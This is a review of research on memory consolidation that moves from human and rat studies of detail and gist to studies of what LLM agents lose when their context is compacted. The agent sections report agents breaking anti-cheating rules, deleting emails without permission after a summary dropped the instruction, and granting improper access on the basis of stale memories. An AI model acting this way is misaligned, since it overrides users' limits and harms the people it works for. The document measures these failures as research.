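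Right after learning, people answered questions about meaning faster than questions about appearance. Two days later the gap was wider, mostly because they had become much slower to answer the appearance questions. The gap after two days was significantly smaller in a control group that had restudied the pairs on the first day instead of recalling them. Lifanov and colleagues conclude that recall and later consolidation together strengthen meaning at the expense of appearance. One likely reason is that people who restudy a picture see its colors again, while people who recall it practice only what they can remember.

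A slow answer can still be correct, so these results concern how easily a detail comes to mind and don't show that it has been lost. They also suggest a complication in the experiment by Krenz and colleagues, who asked both groups to recall as many pictures as possible immediately after seeing them. Because both groups did this, the early recall can't by itself explain the difference between one day and 28 days, but it may have increased the later shift toward meaning.

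### Detail that returns after a reminder

Fear memories in rats become more general with time. A rat that has received electric shocks in one box will freeze when it returns there, and after several weeks it will also freeze in a box it has never entered. It may have forgotten the details that distinguish the two boxes, or it may still remember them but not act on them.

Sekeres, Moscovitch and colleagues (2020), in *Reminders reinstate context-specificity to generalized remote memories in rats*, tried to find out which. They gave 40 rats ten shocks each, pairing every shock with a tone. Thirty days later, they put half of the rats back in the box for 60 seconds as a reminder. Five hours later, they tested these rats for eight minutes in either the original box or a new one. They tested the other 20 rats the same way without a reminder.

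The rats without a reminder froze about equally in both boxes. The reminded rats froze significantly less in the new box than in the original one, so their fear had become specific again. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, a short visit to the new box didn't have this effect.

After the test, Sekeres and colleagues counted the cells that contained c-Fos, a protein that recently active nerve cells produce. Part of the hippocampus was more active in rats tested in the original box than in rats tested in the new one, and a reminder did not significantly change this difference. The anterior cingulate cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, was equally active for both boxes. The group had found the same contrast between the two regions in an earlier study, after both short and long delays. They think that the specific memory persists in the hippocampus while a general one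 develops in the prefrontal cortex, and that cues before the test determine which one guides the rat's behavior.

The rat may instead be relearning the details, because a reminder of this kind exposes it to them again. *Remote memory in a Bayesian model of context fear conditioning (BaconREM)* presents a computer model in which the hippocampus permanently loses the details of a place once the memory is old. A reminder lets the model relearn them, and its simulated fear becomes specific again, as in real rats. The return of specific fear therefore does not by itself show that the original details survived.

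The c-Fos counts suggest that the detailed memory survived, since the hippocampus seems to have responded differently to the boxes even in rats that had no reminder. However, the statistical test pooled the reminded and unreminded rats, so it doesn't establish the difference for the unreminded ones alone. Sekeres and colleagues cite better evidence from other groups, who temporarily silenced the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventral hippocampus (which corresponds to the front of the hippocampus in people) weeks after the shocks. The animals no longer showed general fear, but their fear of the original place was intact. They had not needed a reminder to relearn the place, so they must have kept enough detail to recognize it.

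It is less clear how much of a reminder an old memory needs. *Hippocampal neurogenesis enhancers promote forgetting of remote fear memory after hippocampal reactivation* reports that long reminders reactivated the hippocampus four weeks after training, while short ones of about three minutes did not. Yet a 60-second reminder was enough to change the behavior of Sekeres and colleagues' rats. Reminders can also put memories at risk if the hippocampus is then lost. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, rats that lost the hippocampus after a reminder lost both the specific and the general memory.

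The human evidence is less direct because researchers can't silence parts of a healthy person's brain in the same way. Tompary and Davachi (2017) scanned people as they remembered events that did or didn't overlap. Over time, activity patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus came to reflect what the overlapping events shared. The hippocampal patterns from learning also reappeared when people recalled older events, but more weakly where the shared features were more prominent. The human hippocampus may therefore carry both specific and general information, with some competition between them.

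*Neural correlates and reinstatement of recent and remote memory* (Schommartz, Lembcke and colleagues, 2025) reviews further studies with mixed results. In one, when young adults recalled film clips after seven days, their prefrontal cortex was more active and their hippocampus less active than at first. In others, hippocampal activity stayed stable over a week, three months or years for memories that kept the details of their context, as trace transformation theory predicts.

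### New facts in an old schema

None of these experiments took much account of what the subjects already knew. In *Schemas and memory consolidation*, Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007) made prior knowledge the main variable. They gave rats a taste of one flavor, such as banana, in a start box. The rats then entered an arena 1.6 meters wide with six small sand wells, and had to dig in the one that held more food of that flavor. Each flavor had its own place, and the rats took about a month to learn the six pairs reliably. The researchers then used this task in four experiments.

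| What the researchers did | What the rats could do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Destroyed the hippocampus before training began | They did not learn the pairs |
| Trained 18 rats on six pairs, gave them a single trial on each of two new pairs, and destroyed the hippocampus in ten of them 48 hours later | The ten rats remembered the old pairs and the two new ones, but could not learn any further pairs |
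| Taught other trained rats two new pairs and destroyed the hippocampus after either 3 or 48 hours | They had lost the new pairs if surgery came after 3 hours, and had kept them if it came after 48 |
| Trained nine healthy rats in two rooms, with fixed pairs in one and pairs that changed every two sessions in the other, then taught them two new pairs in each | A day later they remembered the new pairs only in the room with fixed pairs |

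In the last experiment, the rats learned faster in the room with fixed pairs, the only one where they could build a schema of which flavor belonged where. They knew both rooms equally well, so familiarity can't explain the difference. General improvement at such tasks can't explain it either, because when healthy rats from the second experiment moved to another arena with new flavors, they learned about as slowly as they had the first time.

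The table also lacks a test of how losing the hippocampus at 48 hours affects a memory formed without a schema. The researchers had no such memory to test, because rats without a schema didn't remember the new pairs even a day later. In a similar task with new pairs each day, rats forgot steadily over 90 minutes. The researchers instead compared their result with earlier studies, in which memories typically took weeks to become independent of the hippocampus. Their experiments show clearly that a schema helps a rat keep something it has learned in one trial, but the evidence that it also speeds up the move to the neocortex depends on comparing different tasks.

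Rudy and Sutherland offered another explanation for the difference between 3 and 48 hours. According to Morris's summary in *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation*, they argued that the toxin used in the surgery may have briefly disturbed activity outside the hippocampus. This could have damaged a memory that was already in the neocortex but was still stabilizing after 3 hours. If so, the memory of the new pairs didn't have to move from one region to another between the two times. Both accounts place the memory outside the hippocampus by the second day. In a later experiment with rats, described in *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex*, Tse, Takeuchi and colleagues found that learning new pairs switched on genes in the medial prefrontal cortex, which suggests that the neocortex is involved from the start.

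The rats' new knowledge was also precise. They dug at the place for the flavor they had just tasted and ignored the place for the other new flavor. So information doesn't have to become vague when it joins a schema, since a schema can hold an exact fact such as "banana is by the north wall". But digging in the right place can't show whether a rat remembered the one time it had found banana there, because it could have known the location without remembering that event.

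### Schemas and detail in people

In a classic experiment by Bransford and Johnson, people listened to passages that were hard to understand without background knowledge. Brod, Werkle-Bergner and Shing (2013), in *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory*, report that people who received this knowledge beforehand understood and recalled the passages better, but those who received it only afterwards didn't get the same benefit. The experiment shows that a schema can help people remember, but not whether it preserves the details or only the general content.

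Audrain and McAndrews (2022), in *Schemas provide a scaffold for neocortical integration of new memories over time*, separated the effects of time and existing schemas. About 20 people saw a series of objects, each against one of four backgrounds (two beaches and two kitchens). Only some of the objects fitted their background. After ten minutes or three days, people saw each object again and tried to remember its background. Audrain and McAndrews counted a memory as detailed if the person knew which beach or kitchen it was, and as coarse if they knew only that it was a beach or a kitchen.

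Over the three days, the share of objects for which people could name at least the right kind of place fell by about 12 percentage points among those that fitted and by about 32 among those that didn't. Coarse memories became clearly more common for objects that fitted, while the increase for the others was smaller and statistically uncertain. Audrain and McAndrews found that the increase in coarse memories was not explained by a growing bias toward the expected place, such as answering "beach" for a sunhat because sunhats belong there, without remembering anything.

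People also had more detailed memories of the objects that fitted, at both delays, so this result doesn't show that schemas destroy detail. A better explanation is that when someone forgets which beach a sunhat was on, their knowledge of beaches can help them remember that it was on a beach. That knowledge doesn't support the memory of a toaster on a beach, so someone who forgets which beach the toaster was on may lose the whole association.

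In the scans, patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex grew more alike over three days for objects that fitted the same kind of place, but not for the others. People whose medial prefrontal cortex and front hippocampus became more closely coupled after learning also had more coarse memories of fitting objects three days later. The correlation was 0.46 in 17 people and was significant only on a one-sided test. Audrain and McAndrews write that nobody has definitively shown in people the faster consolidation that Tse and colleagues reported in rats.

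The back of the hippocampus came to reflect specific details, and the front came to reflect the general setting. This matches Moscovitch and Gilboa's proposal but contradicts the findings of Dandolo and Schwabe and of Krenz and colleagues. The studies used different delays and different tasks. This study asked people to imagine a scene that was not on the screen, while the others asked them to recognize a picture in front of them. Either difference might explain the conflict. For now, activity at one end of the hippocampus is not a reliable sign of whether a memory is detailed.

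### Expected and unexpected events

An object that doesn't fit its setting is sometimes easier to remember. The SLIMM model predicts that people remember both expected and surprising events well, and events in between worst. In *Knowledge Is Power*, Greve, Cooper and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments to test this prediction and whether the two advantages arise in the same way.

In the first experiment, 24 people saw displays of two kinds of object, for example two umbrellas above three shoes. One kind was worth twice as much as the other, and people had to learn which from feedback. If an umbrella is worth 2 and a shoe 1, the umbrellas are worth 4 in total and the shoes 3. For some pairs of objects, the same kind was worth more on all four trials. For others, the values reversed on the last trial, which surprised anyone who had learned them. For the rest, the values reversed on every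 trial, so people could not form a firm expectation.

Immediately afterwards, people judged whether they had seen each exact combination, such as two umbrellas with three shoes. They couldn't work out how many umbrellas there had been from knowing that umbrellas were worth more. They still remembered the last trial better when it confirmed or broke a rule than when there had been no stable rule.

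The memory advantages for expected and surprising events had different causes. People saw the first trial with each pair before they could know the rule, so any advantage for that trial must have arisen later. Greve and colleagues found that processes after the event contributed to the advantage for expected events but not for surprising ones. Only surprising events improved memory for information unrelated to the rule.

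These results support SLIMM's predictions about behavior, including its prediction that surprising events keep more incidental detail than ordinary ones from the start.

In *Consolidation Differentially Modulates Schema Effects on Memory for Items and Associations*, van Kesteren, Rijpkema and colleagues (2013) note that the effect of prior knowledge varied across earlier studies with the type of memory and the cue used to test it. They tested people on combinations of things seen and touched, and found that the effect of a schema changed differently over time for single items than for the links between them. The exact effect sizes that Audrain and McAndrews or Greve and colleagues report therefore probably apply only to similar tasks.

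### Children and finger movements

Two recent studies complicate the idea that a memory loses detail and becomes more gist-like in a single process. Schommartz and colleagues taught 49 children aged five to seven and 39 young adults the exact positions of objects in scenes, such as a fox in a pine forest. Participants practiced up to four times, with feedback, until they chose the right position at least 83 percent of the time. The researchers scanned their brains as they recalled the positions after half an hour, one night or two weeks.

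In both groups, patterns specific to a scene faded over the two weeks. Patterns that reflected only a general type of scene appeared in the prefrontal cortex of the children but not of the adults. If fading detail automatically left gist behind, the adults should have shown these patterns too. The children had also learned the positions less well and forgot more, so weaker initial learning could partly explain the difference between the groups. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, rated its findings valuable but its evidence incomplete.

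Krenz and colleagues did find more meaning-based patterns in the prefrontal cortex of adults, but after four weeks instead of two. Their participants had seen each picture only three times and had not practiced with feedback. Such patterns may need more time, or weaker initial learning, to appear in adults.

*Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* (Reverberi, Dolfen and colleagues, 2026) extended research on schemas to movement. Sixty young adults learned to press eight keys in the order 4-7-3-8-6-2-5-1. A day later, they practiced a repeating sequence with keys 2 and 3 swapped. One group started at key 4, so the order was 4-7-2-8-6-3-5-1 and six of the eight keys kept their old positions. The other group started the same cycle at key 8, so the order was 8-6-3-5-1-4-7-2 and only one key kept its old position.

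The first group performed better, although both groups repeated the same cycle of movements. They had evidently learned each key's place in the sequence the day before, as well as which key followed which. Compatible practice engaged the primary motor cortex, which controls movement, and reduced its coupling with the hippocampus and other regions involved in new motor learning. The neocortex may therefore take in information that fits a schema through whichever region already handles that kind of knowledge, with no special role for the prefrontal cortex. However, the scans covered only the second day's practice, so they show how a schema helps learning but not how it affects forgetting over the following weeks.

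### The limits of scans, pictures and short delays

A brain region may respond similarly to two pictures because people paid the same kind of attention to both or were preparing the same answer, rather than because the region stores a general version of them. Researchers who call such a pattern "gist-like" are interpreting it, and they can check that interpretation only against what people say or do. Many studies lack this check. *Human brain activity and functional connectivity associated with verbal long-term memory consolidation* reports that hippocampal activity declined over 28 days, and acknowledges that many earlier studies that found such a decline did not measure how much detail people still remembered.

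The delays are also short compared with a human life. The main experiments here that tested people ran for between a few minutes and four weeks. The rats that Tse and colleagues trained remembered the original pairs without a hippocampus four to five months later, but they had practiced those pairs for weeks. A 50-year-old's belief about what they were like at 20 may have gone through three decades of retelling, and no experiment of this kind has lasted nearly that long. Extrapolating from four weeks is risky because a process that is quick at first may later slow down or stop.

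Few of the tasks involve anything that the participants did or cared about. *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition* is an exception. People in a scanner recalled events from their own lives, and were quickest to recall those they had already retrieved several times. If repeated recall also favors meaning over appearance, as Lifanov and colleagues found for pictures, the personal memories that come to mind most easily may be among those with the least visual detail. Researchers can measure how quickly and vividly someone remembers a family dinner from ten years ago, but usually not how accurately, because they seldom have a record of the event to check the memory against, as they do with pictures.

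## Measurements of what agent summaries keep and drop

Unlike researchers who study personal memories, those who study agents usually have the raw log, so they can compare a summary with everything it replaced and count what is missing.

### Different histories with the same summary

Suppose an agent runs ten tests and its summary records only that one failed. The summary would be the same whether test 3 or test 7 failed, so an agent that has only the summary can't reliably tell the user which test it was.

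*KVMEM* (Chai, Wang et al., 2026) states this argument in a general form. Let H be an agent's history and C(H) its compacted version. Because compaction discards information, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). No model, however capable, can tell from that summary alone which history produced it.

The argument applies when the agent has only the summary and nobody knew in advance which differences would matter. An agent that can search its raw log may still find the failed test. If users only ask how many tests failed, a summary that gives the number keeps what they need.

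Tirmazi and colleagues use the same idea to work out how long a summary has to be. They compare compaction to a message from Alice, who knows the whole history, to Bob, who must answer a question that Alice hasn't seen. They prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is the same length as the shortest such message. Mathematicians have already calculated this length for many kinds of question. In the example of the ten tests, Alice needs ten bits if Bob may be asked about any one test, but only four if he will be asked how many failed.

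For some questions, a summary can save little space. Suppose an agent has recorded which 1,000 of a million existing software packages a project uses, and must later say whether any given package is among them. By the formula Tirmazi and colleagues use, a summary that always gives the right answer needs about 10,000 bits, while a plain list of the packages takes about 20,000.

The proof covers a single compaction, which is the most favorable case because later ones can only discard more. It also assumes that whoever asks the question hasn't read the summary to look for gaps. It concerns only the amount of information, so there may be a summary of the minimum length that no language model can write or use.

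In one test, a model's summary preserved much less of the needed information than it could have at its length. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service summarize them. They stated in the prompt that all later questions would ask whether a particular address had been on the list. With the full list in its context, the model answered only 2 percent of the questions wrong. With only the summary, it was wrong 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 percent of the time in three runs, which is no better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size.

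The summaries described the kinds of address on the list, such as fake PayPal pages, malware downloads and sites about hockey in Montreal. Such a description is closer to a schema than to a record, so the model could judge only whether an address was typical of the list. In one run, it wrongly accepted 48 percent of the addresses that were not on it. The test covered one service and one kind of question, and Tirmazi and colleagues caution that other models or prompts may do better.

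A model may notice that a fact is missing from its summary and not invent an answer. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize 2,000 facts about drugs in about 3,000 characters, then tested it on 20 of them. It answered 40 percent correctly and, for the rest, replied that it didn't have the information. The 40 percent is a rough estimate because there were so few questions. It is also surprisingly high, since only about 54 of the facts would fit into 3,000 characters at their original length.

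### Dates and times

In *The Sleeping Agent*, Kyrkewood (2026) tested whether summaries lose some kinds of information more than others. The test used LoCoMo, a set of ten dialogues that average about 600 turns and span up to 32 sessions, with questions about what the speakers said. Kyrkewood's program scored each session for importance. It kept the highest-scoring sessions word for word, discarded the lowest, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 summarize each of the others in a paragraph of three to five sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 1,501 questions using about 4,000 tokens of the kept sessions and summaries.

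The prompt for the paragraphs instructed Haiku to preserve facts about the speakers, causes, decisions and the reasons for them, and plans. Haiku was to discard small talk, repetition and emotional reactions without factual content. The prompt didn't mention dates. A second version added one sentence at the start, which instructed Haiku to preserve all dates, times, durations and ages word for word.

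| | Generic prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Time expressions kept word for word | 3.05% | 62.39% |
| Names kept word for word | 8.03% | 8.22% |
| Mentions of events kept word for word | 5.03% | 5.61% |
| Accuracy on "when" questions | 0.156 | 0.470 |
| Accuracy on questions about a single fact | 0.459 | 0.486 |
| Accuracy on all 1,501 questions | 0.379 | 0.468 |

On "when" questions, the generic prompt did little better than cutting off the older text, which gave an accuracy of 0.137. The added sentence tripled the accuracy, but it was still below the 0.745 that the model reached with the full dialogue in its context. Kyrkewood measured that last figure on only two of the ten dialogues.

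In the paper's example, Caroline tells a friend that she went to an LGBTQ support group the night before, on 7 May. She found it moving and spoke for about ten minutes about coming out to her parents. The generic summary records that Caroline attended a support group, shared her coming-out experience and found it meaningful. The summary written with the added instruction adds only the details that instruction named, the date and the ten minutes. Neither summary mentions her parents.

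Kyrkewood concludes that the generic summaries lost temporal information rather than episodic detail in general, because the model could still use them to answer many questions about specific facts from specific conversations. The accuracy scores support this conclusion better than the word counts, which show that the generic summaries also kept few names or events word for word. However, these counts miss anything that a summary paraphrased.

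The conclusion also depends on what "episodic" means. Kyrkewood uses the word for any specific fact from a particular conversation. In Tulving's sense, which includes when the event happened, a summary without the date keeps the gist of one evening but loses part of what made the memory episodic. An agent that reads it can tell that Caroline went to a support group, but not how long ago, or whether she went before or after another event that spring.

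Two other studies of LoCoMo had similar results. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that agents scored 15.9 points higher overall, and 19.0 points higher on questions about time, when they used original passages instead of notes a model had extracted from them. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), the model had to attach a date to every fact it stored. It turned "two weekends ago" into a calendar date, but it reduced a remark that a novel was gripping to the fact that the speaker had read it.

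### Good scores and missing rules

Salle and colleagues measured the effects of compaction on much longer tasks, using three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce published machine-learning research. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program without seeing the source code. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a test. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the researchers set compaction thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

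The threshold made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. Gemini, which has a window of the same size, compacted too rarely to be informative. The threshold mattered more for GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, which scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

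Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file that the agent could open after each compaction. On PaperBench, this worked no better than ordinary summaries for any of the three models that compacted regularly, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it. An agent with access to the raw log therefore won't necessarily make good use of it.

The summaries left out rules even though scores stayed stable. The ProgramBench instructions give three rules against cheating only once, at the start: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. A later summary can't restore a rule that an earlier one omitted, unless something else in the context repeats it.

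The average number of omitted rules varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models also compacted most often, so they probably account for most of the later summaries. Part of the increase from the first summary to the thirtieth may therefore come from the changing mix of models. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the omitted rules, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of a person who checked 110 summaries.

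The researchers then examined 44 real user sessions with Claude Code and found 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction occurred. The next summary kept 81 percent of them. It dropped 6.2 percent of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. A user might ask for a login page with a password-reset link, ask the agent to pause for review after each step, and tell it not to touch the payments folder. The summary would probably include the reset link, but each of the other two instructions would have more than a one-in-three chance of being dropped.

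Benchmarks tend to hide such losses because the goal stays the same, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work remains on disk. After compaction, an agent can open a half-finished program and see what it was building, but not that the payments folder is off limits. Most scores also measure the finished product, so an agent can break a rule and still do well.

When Salle and colleagues scored every run that broke a rule as zero, scores fell as the number of compactions rose. Runs without compaction averaged 0.03 below the mean for their task, and runs with 32 or more averaged 0.28 below. But runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to cheat.

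In ProgramBench, agents later broke a rule in 0.6 percent of cases where a summary had omitted it and 0.3 percent where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 omitted instructions that became relevant again and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept. This comparison is more direct but inconclusive, since either difference could be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context.

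Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found a clearer effect. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed even an instruction it had just received.

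More severe compaction can lower scores. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) uses search, coding and workspace tasks that an agent reliably solves with its full context, then has a model reduce that context to 10 percent of its length. Success rates fell to between 46.0 and 68.5 percent, depending on the compacting model. The stable scores that Salle and colleagues found therefore don't hold for every kind of task or every degree of compression.

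### Uncertain remarks stored as facts

A summary can also keep a claim but lose any sign of how certain it was. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studies mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations and store them for later sessions. In the main experiments, an agent decides whether a fictional employee, Alice, may use various company resources. She has permission only to view them, but the agent's memory wrongly describes her as an administrator. The agent can grant a request, deny it, or pass it to someone else if it can't tell what her permissions are.

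Such an error can arise without any intent to deceive. Kwon wrote four conversations in which someone correctly mentions that Alice has become an administrator, and the talk then moves on to other things. The company later withdraws the promotion, but the memory product never receives the conversation in which this happens. In one case, mem0 stored the statement "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". LangMem stored that it had happened "last week", which would soon be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly granted 69 percent of Alice's requests when it used mem0's record and 75 percent when it used LangMem's. When the original conversation included the correction, both products updated the record and the agent wrongly granted none of her requests.

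Kwon next put different versions of the false claim directly into the agent's prompt to test which part of the wording mattered. Given "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81 percent of requests. That figure depends on the mix of requests, so it is useful mainly for comparison with other wordings. When the claim was that Alice was "probably" an administrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 granted no improper requests, Llama 3.1 70B granted 24 percent, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B granted 40 percent. Adding that a user had made the claim hardly changed the results, except with Haiku. Adding "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models.

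An agent may therefore act more cautiously on an uncertain claim, but only if its memory preserves the uncertainty. As a control, Kwon used a store that kept every remark word for word. With this store, Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted no requests improperly, but the other four models largely ignored the casual phrasing and still did so. Kwon also instructed the model that extracts the facts to preserve any doubt the speaker expressed. This reduced wrongly granted requests from 45 to 10 percent when the remarks were uncertain. Statements that were confident from the start stayed confident, and the agent still acted on them.

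Some of the remarks that Kwon calls hedged are only casual. For example, "Alice made admin last Friday" expresses no doubt for a memory product to remove. A smaller test separates hedged remarks from casual ones more clearly. It used Zep, which stores facts as a network of dated links. Zep turned a rumor of a promotion into a plain fact for 11 of 12 people, but never did so when the remark contained "probably". *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites another analysis by Kwon, in which 55 percent of the notes based on conversational hearsay lost the original claim's degree of certainty, compared with 7 percent of those based on business email. Because Kwon invented the scenarios about Alice, they show how the error can happen but not how common it is.

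Missing evidence can be harder to notice than a missing fact. For example, a record that Alice is an administrator doesn't show that the claim began as a rumor. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models that had a wrong conclusion in memory, without the work behind it, confidently repeated it. With an empty memory, they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly declined when Zahn and Chana asked it about facts that its summary had lost.

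### What the prompt and the model treat as important

Summaries tend to lose material that is rarely needed for the next step of the work. An agent can finish a login page without knowing when the user asked for it, how sure the user was, or which folder the agent was supposed to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task, and that they need a rule only to continue it correctly.

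Kyrkewood and Kwon's experiments show that a prompt can change what a model keeps. But Salle and colleagues' prompt already included a request for constraints that should persist, and GPT-5.3-Codex still omitted nearly all of the rules. The Codex CLI prompt, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), also includes a request for constraints and user preferences, but not for dates or for how certain a claim was.

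Results also depend on the models, and the studies used quite different ones.

| Study | Published | Models that wrote the summaries or notes | Models that then used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahn and Chana | March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same model |
| Kwon | June 2026 | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Tirmazi and colleagues | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | The same model |
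| Kyrkewood | August 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | August 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-E4B, GPT-5.4-mini | Mainly gpt-oss-120b |
| Salle and colleagues | October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Usually the same model |

Newer models may keep more in their summaries. GPT-5.4 omitted fewer rules than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, but Salle and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from better summaries in general or from different training.

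Wang and colleagues examined most closely what determines whether a summary keeps an instruction. They inserted instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17 percent of them on average, compared with 81 percent in the real Claude Code sessions. Part of the gap is probably because they mostly tested smaller models and built many of their histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics. But even with instructions that occurred naturally in reports of software problems, no model kept more than 28.6 percent.

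In one set of histories, gpt-oss-120b's summaries kept 9.1 percent of instructions as originally worded and 22.0 percent when the words "This is an important constraint" came first. Most models also kept more of the instructions that came late in the history, close to the request for a summary. Models kept instructions about how to reach an answer least often, and tended to keep preferences between equally good answers most often. An instruction to check with the user before acting is therefore especially likely to be dropped if the user gives it early and without emphasis.

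Wang and colleagues got much better results by storing the instructions separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copied any lasting instruction to a list, which the program attached to the summary after compaction. The list contained more than 90 percent of the instructions. With the list attached, models chose the action that complied with the instruction at least 93 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent with the summary alone.

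## Experiments on rewriting the same experience many times

An agent that works for days summarizes its own summaries, and an agent with long-term notes may edit the same notes hundreds of times. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarization "semantic drift". They propose safeguards but don't test how much drift occurs. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of ways to shrink a model's memory, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) write that researchers almost never measure the repeated compaction that agents perform.

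Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They held an agent's experience fixed and varied how a model turned it into general notes. They released the experiments in May and later extended them.

### The puzzles and the three conditions

The most controlled experiments used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and the model has to write a short program that makes the same change. Zhang and colleagues generated their puzzles by combining six ways of selecting shapes with seven things to do to them. One puzzle might require recoloring the largest shape, and another keeping only the shapes inside a frame.

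The model then writes notes for later use. Each note describes when a strategy applies and what its steps are, and the solver reads all the notes alongside a new puzzle. The researchers compared three ways of using the same solved puzzles:

- In the one-pass condition, the model reads all the solved puzzles together and writes its notes from them.
- In the streamed condition, it reads them one at a time or in small batches. At each update it also sees its existing notes, which it may keep, merge, rewrite or drop.
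- In the episode-only condition, the model writes no general notes. The solver reads the earlier puzzles with their solutions.

Streaming is the closest to normal use, because a working agent's experience arrives bit by bit.

An agent that learns from its own attempts may record its mistakes, so poor notes could reflect poor experience. In one run, GPT-5.4 saw its failed attempts as well as its successes, and two of its five final notes described a rule for tidying up letter-like shapes that no puzzle used. The researchers traced this rule to a recurring error in the failed programs. For the main test, they therefore supplied a correct program for every puzzle. The one-pass and streamed notes came from the same correct solutions, so any difference in their usefulness had to come from the way the model wrote them.

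However, better note-writing wouldn't protect an agent from bad experience. *Memory Contagion* (2026), a study of how an evaluator's bias spreads through an agent's memory, reports that biased experiences influenced an agent's later behavior even with perfect consolidation, and even when only 20 percent of its memories were biased. Part of this result is shaky, since an effect for "authority" bias appeared in one run but in none of the next 15.

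### From 19 solved puzzles to 10

GPT-5.4 solved a set of 19 puzzles without any notes. Zhang and colleagues then streamed the same puzzles, with their correct solutions, through the note-writing process for ten rounds. With the resulting notes, the model solved only 10 of them. With one-pass notes, which the model wrote while seeing all the original solutions together, its accuracy stayed at the ceiling even after 50 repetitions. Repetition alone evidently did not cause the drop.

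According to the abstract, the model "fails on 54%" of these puzzles, but the figure in the main text is 46 percent. The accuracy in the published graph corresponds to nine failures out of 19, or 47.4 percent, so the abstract's figure seems to be an approximate success rate mislabeled as a failure rate.

The result was less dramatic over ten repeated runs. Accuracy on the 19 puzzles averaged 70.0 percent with one-pass notes and 55.8 percent with streamed notes, so one-pass notes no longer look harmless. The starting point of 100 percent is also doubtful, because the researchers don't report a score from repeated runs without notes on these puzzles. If they chose puzzles that the model happened to solve once, it would probably miss some of them on a second attempt without notes.

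A larger test avoids this problem. It uses the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time over ten runs without notes.

| Notes available to the solver | Average accuracy over ten runs | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Streamed notes after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Streamed notes after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round the average had hardly changed, but the model no longer solved 11 of the puzzles in any run. Bad luck probably doesn't explain this, because a model that solves a puzzle half the time would fail it ten times in a row in only one case in 1,024. The other 22 puzzles had become easier, since the model must have solved them about 83 percent of the time to average 55.1 percent overall. The first notes had helped the model with some puzzles and kept it from solving others. After ten rounds, the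 model could still solve 20 of the puzzles, but only about 64 percent of the time.

### Improvement followed by decline

Notes often help at first. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent without notes completed 20 percent of its purchases correctly. With notes that a system called Agent Workflow Memory had produced from 8 examples, it completed 64 percent. With notes from 128 examples, it again completed only 20 percent.

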